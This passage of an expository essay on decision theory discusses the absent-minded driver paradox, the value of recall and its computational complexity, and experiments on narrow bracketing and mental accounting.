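A procedure that makes the group consistent does not pool its members' information. Eve may have voted no on teaching because she alone has read a serious complaint from the candidate's former students. If she doesn't mention it, the other two outvote her, and the committee makes a consistent decision without a fact that might have changed their minds.

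## A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

One person may lack a fact she used to know, just as a committee member may lack a fact that a colleague knows. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with a driver planning his late-night trip home from a bar. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance.

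*Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three independent conditions: people never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and they can always tell past decisions from future ones. The driver fails the last condition because, at an exit, he cannot tell whether the other exit is behind him or ahead of him. Piccione and Rubinstein call this extreme kind of imperfect recall absentmindedness.

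### The plan made in the bar

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him 1, always leaving would give him 0, and tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25 on average.

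Randomising helps the driver because he has to use one rule at both exits, and without a coin that rule makes him choose the same action at each. It can't raise the best expected payoff of an ordinary team, whose members can each have their own rule. The driver needs a fresh toss at each exit. If he tossed once in the bar and kept to the result, he would again choose the same action at both exits and could not get more than 1.

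The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that this effect requires absentmindedness, as *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) notes.

Isbell interpreted such problems as describing an organisation whose agents share its interests and act at different times. The organisation may have to give them all the same instructions to keep things simple. In the driver's case, it would post one guard at each exit with the same written orders, and neither guard would know which exit he was at. The driver is therefore a distributed agent, even though he is one person.

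*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a modern example. A company wants to find out which content people like, so it installs the same recommendation program on many phones, which then have to work for a day without contacting it or each other. If the program never randomises, every user sees the same content and the company learns little. If there are two phones and each tosses a coin to choose between two articles, both articles get tested half the time.

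### Second thoughts at the exit

Once the driver reaches an exit, he may want to review his plan. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips. Over many trips, the first exit therefore accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, of his visits to exits. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as his probability of being at the first exit.

Suppose he now chooses a single probability p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p. His expected payoff is

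0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This equals 1.6 at the planned probability of 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he wants to abandon the plan. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Abandoning the plan is also a mistake, because a driver who reasons like this at every exit continues with probability 1/3, and his trips are worth only 1 on average.

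The calculation assumes that he continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit. But if he accepts the argument now, he would have accepted it at the first exit too. With p = 1/3, his probability of being at the first exit is 3/4, and the best p becomes 1/2. Repeating this correction leads to p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only probability he would not want to revise, but its expected payoff is just 1.19.

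If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving seems to be worth 2. If he is the sort of driver who leaves, though, he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0. That makes continuing better again, and the same reasoning repeats.

The switch to 1/3 would make sense for a slightly different driver. Suppose he follows the plan without thinking on almost every visit, but on rare occasions, equally likely at either exit he reaches, he stops to think and can reset the probability for the rest of the trip. If he had already passed an exit, he continued there with probability 2/3, so resetting to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The original driver's mistake is to treat a change of mind that would happen on every trip as a rare exception.

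### Changing only the present decision

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He also knows that he will reason in the same way at the other exit. To test the plan, he should therefore keep his behaviour at the other exit at 2/3 and ask whether he would gain by acting differently now:

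- If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues from the first exit, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, which makes continuing worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. His expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver can't gain by changing his decision, so he has no reason to give up the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same test and prove that every best plan passes it, in this problem and in others.

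The figure of 1.6 is higher than the 4/3 that he expected in the bar, which looks like another inconsistency. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, explains the difference with a passenger whose car leaves at each exit with probability 1/2. At the start, he thinks that the car will pass both exits with probability 1/4. At an exit, this rises to 1/3, although he always knew he would get that far. If he can pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the car passes both, he expects to lose $5 on it at the start, but at an exit he expects to gain $3.33. If he buys a ticket at every exit, he earns $5 a trip on average, because he buys a second ticket only on the trips that reach the second exit, and on those trips tickets are worth more than $30 on average.

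The driver's 1.6 is also an average over visits to exits, so trips that reach the second exit count twice. It is the right figure for a bet that somebody offers him at each exit, but it isn't the average payoff of a trip. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the change in his evaluation gives him no real reason to change his plan.

The test treats the driver as a team of selves, one for each visit to an exit, who share a goal and take each other's behaviour as given. Like a team at a person-by-person optimum, these selves can settle on a plan that isn't the best one. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. Always continuing is best, but a driver who always leaves also passes the test. He knows he is at the first exit, because he never reaches the second. Leaving gives him 1, while continuing would give him 0,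 because he expects to leave at the next exit. Aumann and colleagues accept that the selves may fail to coordinate on the best plan, and reply that the driver can coordinate them only before he sets out.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom is equally likely to act first. With the original payoffs, in the equilibrium where both use the same rule, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, point out that his version has another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. They get home if the one who continues acts first, so their expected payoff is 2. The driver can't copy them because he can't tell which agent he is supposed to be.

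### One rule used at two points

The earlier proof that each decision should maximise expected payoff given its own input relies on changing one decision's response while keeping everything else fixed. The driver can't change his response at one exit alone, because both of his decisions have the same input, "I am at an exit", and he has only one response to it.

If the driver continues at the first exit with probability p₁ and at the second with probability p₂, his expected payoff is p₁(4 − 3p₂). If he could choose the two probabilities separately, he would set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 and get 4. But he can't tell the exits apart, so he has to raise or lower both together. When both are 2/3, a small increase in p₁ raises the payoff by twice that increase, and the same increase in p₂ lowers it by the same amount, so the effects cancel.

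The test that Aumann and colleagues use compares the same two effects. Continuing instead of leaving gains 2 at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Conditioning on "I am at an exit" therefore still shows whether a small change in the rule would help, but it can miss the benefit of a large one. With the payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a driver who always leaves gains nothing by changing either decision alone but gains 1 by changing both.

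Functional decision theory avoids this problem by counting a rule's effects everywhere the driver uses it. In updateless decision theory, a closely related view, the driver asks which rule he would have judged best before he observed anything. Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* represents the trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's rule once for each exit, with a new random number each time. The rule that maximises the program's average payoff takes the exit for one-third of the random numbers, which is the plan the driver made in the bar.

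Unlike Newcomb's problem, this puzzle has no predictor. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that the driver's poor memory is enough to link his two decisions.

The right answer also depends on how he assigns probabilities to the exits. He can count visits, as above, which gives the first exit a probability of 3/5 under the plan. Or he can count trips, dividing each trip's original probability equally among the exits it reaches, which gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. The same choice divides "thirders" from "halvers" in the Sleeping Beauty problem, about a woman who wakes once or twice and can't remember an earlier waking. The table shows, for each method, the probability of continuing that the driver would be content with.

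| What he thinks he is choosing | What he counts | Probability of continuing | Average payoff of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, in the bar | Trips | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| His action at this exit only | Visits | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| His action at this exit only | Trips | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| One rule for this exit and later ones | Visits | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| One rule for all exits, including any he has passed | Visits | 0.53 | 1.28 |
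| One rule for all exits, including any he has passed | Trips | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Two of the methods he could use at an exit agree with the plan. One combines causal decision theory, in which a choice changes only what it causes, with counting visits. The other combines evidential decision theory, in which a choice is also evidence of what the person does in identical situations, with counting trips. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues explain that, in general, the best plan remains acceptable under either method when the time comes to act. The other two combinations fail because they count the second exit too often or not often enough. For example, a driver who chooses one rule for all exits but counts visits gives double weight to trips that pass through both, although each trip has only one payoff.

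Each of the three main approaches still has critics. Choosing the plan in advance ignores the driver's beliefs at the exit, and Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason to forbid him from using those beliefs to reconsider. They imagine a program that works out the best plan at each exit and then lets him use a fixed probability for the rest of the trip instead. If he assumes that he declined this option at any earlier exit, he should sometimes accept it now. The reply that he would have accepted it earlier for the same reason already treats his decisions as linked.

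Piccione and Rubinstein object to holding the other decision fixed. They argue that the driver has no reason to think he will change his mind only once. If he faces identical circumstances again, he will presumably reason the same way and change his mind again.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post objects that updateless decision theory gets the right answer without using the probability that the driver is at the first exit, which makes it unsatisfying as an account of what he should believe. He would need that probability if somebody offered him a bet on where he was. Applying the theory also requires knowing which decisions use the same rule. The puzzle specifies this, but it would be less clear for a driver who was more tired at the second exit than at the first.

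The disagreement hardly changes the practical advice. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that a driver who can commit to the best plan should obviously do so. The same advice applies to a designer who writes one rule for many copies of a program, because she chooses the rule before any copy runs.

### What forgetting costs

With perfect recall, the driver would continue at the first exit, leave at the second and get 4, three times his best expected payoff without it. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) call this ratio the value of recall. It measures the benefit of remembering what one already knew or did, not of learning anything new.

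They prove that when one person acts alone, forgetting can lower the best expected payoff only if she is absentminded or chance affects the outcome. Otherwise she can fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, so she has nothing to remember. For absentmindedness, they also give an upper limit on the ratio of the best expected payoff with recall to the best without it. To get home, the driver has to continue once and leave once at exits he can't tell apart. A fair coin achieves this with probability 1/4, so recall can multiply his payoff by at most 4, whatever the payoffs are. The actual ratio is 3 because reaching the motel also has some value. In their worst case, a man has to choose left for the first half of his turns and right for the second half, but forgets everything after each turn. Over ten turns, his chance of success is 1 in 1,024.

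When chance is involved, forgetting can do harm even without absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a battlefield on which one officer sees the enemy and decides whether to attack, while another controls the artillery. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Holding back is worth 2, firing at the correct side 3, and firing at the wrong side −6. If the officers can't communicate, their best plan is for the first to attack only when the enemy is on the right and for the second always to fire right, which gives an average of 2.5. When the first officer sees the enemy on the left, he would like to attack and have the artillery fire left, but the artillery officer can't know that he has changed the plan.

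A person who reads a detailed report in the morning and forgets it by evening is in the same position. Piccione and Rubinstein add that someone can forget the details and still remember the conclusion. If the first officer can send the single word "left" or "right", the payoff rises to 3, the same as if both officers had seen the enemy.

Recall, like other information, can do harm when people have different goals. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to trust an investment program with her money after a free trial. If the program can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because cheating during the trial would end the game before it got her money. If it can tell, it will take her money once the trial ends. Alice foresees this and declines to invest, so both do worse than if the program couldn't tell.

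### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has a single peak, which is easy to find. With more decisions it can have many. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give an example that amounts to a traveller at a series of junctions. The first two look alike, and at each she can go left, straight on or right. The last looks different and offers roads X and Y. Left, then right, then X is worth 5, right followed at once by Y is worth 1, and every other route is worth 0. Three of her possible plans are:

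- Always go straight on, and take X at the last junction. This is worth 0, but she can't gain by changing one decision on a single occasion.
- Always go right, and take Y. This is worth 1, and she can't gain even by changing one of her two rules everywhere it applies.
- Go left or right with equal probability, and take X. This is the best plan, and it is worth 1.25.

When the driver has more than one rule, she therefore has to choose the rules together, like any other team, as well as count every use of each one.

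Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, even when the person has only one rule and no route has more than three steps. The problem is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, but with perfect recall a single person's best plan can always be found in reasonable time. The plans that pass the test of Aumann and colleagues are exactly those that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, so a computer can look for them by repeatedly adjusting a plan to raise its payoff. These plans are easier to find than the best plan, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a new class of problems without absentmindedness that a computer can solve quickly.

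Researchers have only recently compared methods on larger problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 test cases, including some about AI systems that must delete private data or must not be able to tell a safety test from real use. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny cases. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, searches only for plans that satisfy the first-order conditions. It usually found such plans much faster than standard uphill climbing, and they were at least as good.

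## A shopper who makes related choices one at a time

The absent-minded driver cannot recover the fact he has forgotten, but people also treat related choices as separate when they have all the facts. Economists call this narrow bracketing, and they call considering the choices together broad bracketing. A narrow bracketer resembles a distributed agent even when she makes all her decisions at the same moment, because each decision uses only part of what she knows.

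### Two choices on one page

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to examine two decisions and then answer both:

- choose between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
- choose between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

Only 16 per cent of people chose B, and only 13 per cent chose C. The most popular combination was A and D, which 73 per cent chose. Adding up the results shows what is wrong with it:

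| Combination | With probability 25% | With probability 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D together, but each outcome is $10 better. Because the gambles in B and D are separate draws, A and D can sometimes turn out better, but nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose them. When Tversky and Kahneman presented each combination as a single gamble, everyone chose B and C.

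The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. Both decisions are about the same gamble. If we add $1,000 to every outcome in the second decision, D becomes B, and C becomes a sure gain of $250. Someone who chooses A and D therefore gives up the gamble for $240 in the first decision and turns down the equivalent of $250 for it in the second. The bookmaker whose branches bought a ticket at 60 pence and sold it at 40 made the same kind of mistake.

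Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that almost any narrow bracketer can make this mistake. She is safe only if adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble always changes the sure sum she would accept instead by exactly that amount. Otherwise, there is a pair of independent choices in which she picks a combination that is worse in the same sense as A and D.

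### Real stakes and combined choices

In Tversky and Kahneman's test, 73 per cent of people chose A and D when the money was imaginary, and 60 per cent did when the stakes were real but small. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test in London with amounts 100 times smaller, in pounds. Participants learned a day ahead that they would receive £22 for coming, so that a loss would feel like a loss of their own money. Of the 53 people who played for real stakes, 28 per cent chose A and D and 11 per cent chose B and C. Among people who answered the same questions for a flat fee, 34 per cent chose A and D, which is not significantly different. When the imaginary stakes were 100 times larger, 54 per cent chose A and D.

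Other participants made a single choice among the four possible combinations, with the sums already worked out. Rabin and Weizsäcker also made this comparison in a survey of the general US population, using imaginary money and some new problems.

| Problem | Average cost of choosing A and D | Chose A and D in two separate decisions | Chose A and D from four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, real stakes | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
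| Original, survey | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| New problem with a sure gain of $850 | $75 | 40% | 3% |
| New problem with a sure option of $0 | $50 | 50% | 29% |

Working out the sums nearly eliminated the mistake in the first three rows. The last row shows that people also choose badly for other reasons, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation for that result.

They estimated from the survey that people bracketed narrowly in 89 per cent of their decisions. The estimate unrealistically assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, but the evidence against broad bracketing doesn't depend on that assumption. Two groups in the survey faced the same 16 possible combinations, divided into separate decisions in different ways. Broad bracketers would have chosen alike in both groups, whatever their attitudes to risk. At most 33 per cent of the choices fit that pattern.

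### Testing one person at a time

These experiments can show that people do not bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed a test that can reject either description. Their participants made five decisions, each with one or two parts, and the payoff depended only on the total across a decision's parts.

In a simplified version, a shopper has 12 tokens to spend at each of two shops, and her payoff is the number of apples or the number of pears she buys, whichever is smaller. At one shop an apple costs 1 token and a pear costs 2, and at the other the prices are reversed. If she treats each shop separately, she buys 4 of each fruit at both, for a payoff of 8. If she considers them together, she buys 12 apples where apples are cheap and 12 pears where pears are cheap, for a payoff of 12.

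Ellis and Freeman tested for narrow bracketing by repeating the same part in different decisions, because a narrow bracketer buys the same things at a given shop whatever the other shop offers. They tested for broad bracketing by comparing decisions that shared some possible totals. A broad bracketer's preferences between totals must be consistent across decisions, however each total is split between the parts. Neither test requires the researcher to know what the person likes.

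Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments, on investing, dividing money between two strangers, and shopping for invented goods with known payoffs. Depending on the experiment, 40 to 43 per cent of participants passed the test for narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent passed the test for broad bracketing. The rest failed both. When Ellis and Freeman allowed for errors and matched each person to the description that fitted best, they classified 74 per cent as narrow bracketers, 13 per cent as broad bracketers, and only 6 per cent as something in between. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

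The difference also affects what an observer can infer from a single choice. In one part of the experiment with strangers, all the broad bracketers gave one person $14 and the other $2, which looks unfair. In the other part they gave the first person nothing and the second $12, so each stranger received $14. Narrow bracketers divided the money almost equally within each part.

### A team of selves

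None of this explains why people bracket narrowly. Chen Lian (2021), in *A Theory of Narrow Thinking*, derives the behaviour from missing information. When his shopper buys food, she knows the price of food but does not have the price of petrol in mind. When she buys petrol, she knows its price but does not have the price of food in mind. Lian defines a narrow thinker as someone who makes at least two such decisions, each using some information that the other lacks. This excludes a shopper who forgets nothing between purchases, because she still has all her earlier information when she makes later decisions.

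Lian treats the shopper as a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, with one self for each purchase. The shopper's payoff is strictly concave, so her selves cannot get stuck at a poor person-by-person optimum, as the players in Hi-Lo can. A shopper who has the same vague knowledge of prices at every purchase is a monolithic agent with poor information rather than a narrow thinker, and she still knows what she will do at the other shop.

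Suppose the shopper has £100 a week and normally spends £40 on food, spends £40 on petrol and saves £20. Having 1 per cent less of anything makes a little more of it 2 per cent more valuable to her. The price of food now rises by 10 per cent. Let f, g and s be the percentage changes in the food she buys, the petrol she buys and the amount she saves. For small changes, her best response can be worked out as follows:

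1. Another pound spent on food should be worth as much as another pound saved. This requires 2f + 10 = 2s, so f = s − 5.
2. Her spending and saving must still add up to £100, so 0.4(f + 10) + 0.4g + 0.2s = 0.
3. If she has the new food price in mind when she buys petrol, she also makes another pound of petrol worth as much as another pound saved, so g = s. The solution is f = −7, g = −2 and s = −2.
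4. If she buys petrol without the news about food, g = 0. The solution is then f = −8.3 and s = −3.3.

In the last case, she cuts food more because she knows she won't cut petrol to help pay for it. If she cut food by only 7 per cent, as a fully informed shopper would, her savings would fall by 6 per cent. She would be making the same mistake as a sales office that imitates headquarters.

### Mental accounts without budgets

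Mental accounting is the economist Richard Thaler's term for people's habit of treating money as if it belonged to separate funds. The usual model assumes a fixed budget for each kind of good. A shopper with a fixed food budget of £40 would respond to the 10 per cent price increase by buying about 10 per cent less food and changing nothing else. Lian's shopper has no such budget, but she behaves partly as if she did. The table adds two other changes to the same example.

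| Change | News reaches both purchases | News reaches only the food purchase | Fixed food budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price rises by 10 per cent | Buys 7% less food | Buys 8.3% less food | Buys 10% less food |
| Any given amount of food becomes 10 per cent more valuable to her at the margin | Buys 3% more food | Buys 1.7% more food | Buys the same amount |
| She receives £3 labelled "for food" | Spends £1.20 more on food | Spends £2 more on food | Spends £3 more on food |

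In each row, the missing information moves her four-ninths of the way from the fully informed choice to the fixed budget. Lian proves that this fraction is the same for all three kinds of change, and connects each of them with a known pattern:

- When petrol becomes more expensive, people cut back on it more than standard theory predicts, but by less than a fixed petrol budget would require. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found this in 2013.
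- People respond too little to changes in what they want. In an example from Chip Heath and Jack Soll, a customer who sets out to buy trousers likes none in the shop but buys a pair anyway.
- British households spend a large part of the government's Winter Fuel Payment on fuel, although they are free to spend it on anything.

Her response can be too strong or too weak, depending on how she would have adjusted the other purchase. After the price increase, she cuts food too much because she doesn't free up money by buying less petrol. When she wants more food, she buys too little of it for the same reason.

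The money is also no longer interchangeable between uses. After the price increase, the shopper who buys petrol without the news would gain about 6.7 per cent more from her last pound if she spent it on food instead of petrol. Neither self notices, because they have different estimates of what another pound is worth.

Lian's model predicts when the pattern should be strongest. A model with fixed budgets can do this only if it also explains where the budgets come from. In Lian's model, people with small savings should show more mental accounting. If the shopper saved only £5 and spent the rest equally on food and petrol, she would cut food by 9.5 per cent in the last case, close to the 10 per cent cut under a fixed budget. The effect should also be larger for goods that take up a larger share of spending.

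The size of the effect in practice depends on how much of what the shopper learns about one price is used in deciding on the other purchase. Lian suggests about a quarter, partly because a classic memory study found that, after five days, people retained roughly 25 per cent of what they had learned. He then considers a good that makes up a fifth of spending in a household that spends 5.8 times as much as it saves. If a 10 per cent price increase would make a fully informed shopper buy 1 per cent less of this good, his narrow thinker would buy at least 3 per cent less. He acknowledges that the share of information used is hard to measure. Laboratory tests of memory for lists may be a poor guide to how well people remember petrol prices.

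### When both choices are in sight

Tversky and Kahneman printed both decisions on the same page and told people to examine both before answering, so a literal lack of information cannot explain why people chose A and D. Lian concedes this in a footnote and suggests that people may still be in a different state of mind for each decision, because the decisions take effort, or that narrow bracketing may have other causes.

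A shopper who cannot see her other decision should still take it into account. Ellis and Freeman point out that Lian's shopper allows for what she expects to buy elsewhere, while a narrow bracketer acts as though she will buy nothing elsewhere. In the example with apples and pears, suppose the shopper sees only the prices at the shop she is in but knows that the other shop has the opposite prices more than two-thirds of the time. She should still spend all her tokens on the cheaper fruit. A narrow bracketer would buy 4 of each however often the prices were opposite.

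There are at least three ways to explain the choice of A and D by someone who has read both decisions.

**The other decision is not in mind.** This extends Lian's explanation to decisions shown on a single page. If it is right, separating the decisions should make the mistake more common, and drawing attention to both should make it less common. Rabin and Weizsäcker put the two decisions on separate screens, with other tasks in between. The share choosing A and D fell from 53 to 44 per cent in one problem and rose from 36 to 43 per cent in another, so separation had no consistent effect. In online experiments, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts. More people did, but the share of broad bracketers hardly changed. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had looked at enough information to bracket broadly.

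Lian cites some contrary evidence, a 1992 study by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky in which people were less willing to gamble when they decided on several gambles in sequence than when they decided on them together. Information that is out of mind may therefore affect choices in some tasks, even if it does not explain them in this one.

**The person never adds up the outcomes**, even though she has both decisions in mind. This fits the sharp fall in mistakes when Rabin and Weizsäcker added up the outcomes for people. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) develops a general theory along these lines, in which people can think about and connect only a limited number of facts at once. They may know everything relevant to refinancing a mortgage and still fail to see what follows from it. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) reviews research that explains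 many apparently separate anomalies as ways of reducing the amount of information people have to process.

The difficulty does not seem to be arithmetic. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey, people who solved three mathematical problems correctly chose the worse combination only 9 percentage points less often than others, and people with a bachelor's degree chose it 5 points more often. Neither difference was significant. Some people also start the computation but do not use it. In Ellis and Freeman's online shopping experiment, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers used a calculator to work out the payoff of a bundle they could get only by combining both parts.

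**The person's preferences apply to each choice separately.** She may enjoy the sure gain and dread the sure loss as two distinct events, and not care about the total. Choosing A and D would then not be a mistake by her own standards. Rabin and Weizsäcker mention a theory that could justify this when people learn the results at different times, since good and bad news can matter in itself. They reject it for their experiment because the results came at the same time. Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment is stronger evidence against separate preferences, because the payoffs depended only on the total and the goods were invented. Most participants still bracketed narrowly and earned less money as a result.

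The comparison between separate and combined choices cannot settle the matter, because it changes several things at once. Presenting the four combinations brings the two decisions together, does the addition and replaces two outcomes with one. A better experiment would keep the two original decisions and vary what comes with them. Some people would have to restate the other decision before answering each one, while others would see the four totals printed beside the decisions. The three explanations predict different results:

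| Explanation | Effect of restating the other decision | Effect of printing the totals |
|---|---|---|
| The other decision is not in mind | Fewer people choose A and D | Fewer people choose A and D |
| The person does not do the computation | Little change | Fewer people choose A and D |
| Preferences apply to each choice separately | Little change | Little change |

Printing the totals might also lead people to think of the results as one outcome, so the experimenter should ask those who switch whether they think their earlier answer was a mistake.

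In *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021), participants choose between different amounts of extra work and pay. One group must do 15 tasks whatever they choose. A second group chooses from a list that already includes those 15 tasks in the totals. A third group sees the same list as the first but has no compulsory tasks. Broad bracketers in the first group should choose as if they had seen the totals, while narrow bracketers should choose as if they had no compulsory tasks. Participants in the first group have just read about the 15 tasks and need only add 15 to each number, so difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to explain why someone ignores them.

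Outside the laboratory, the most useful observation is how people respond to lasting differences in prices or wages. A shopper can learn a price that stays high for months and remember it wherever she shops, so Lian's model predicts that mental accounting will fade. There is less reason to expect it to fade if she never adds up her purchases or if she cares about each one separately. Lian cites research on working hours that fits his prediction. People work only slightly more on days when their wages are higher, but they respond more strongly when the wage change lasts longer.
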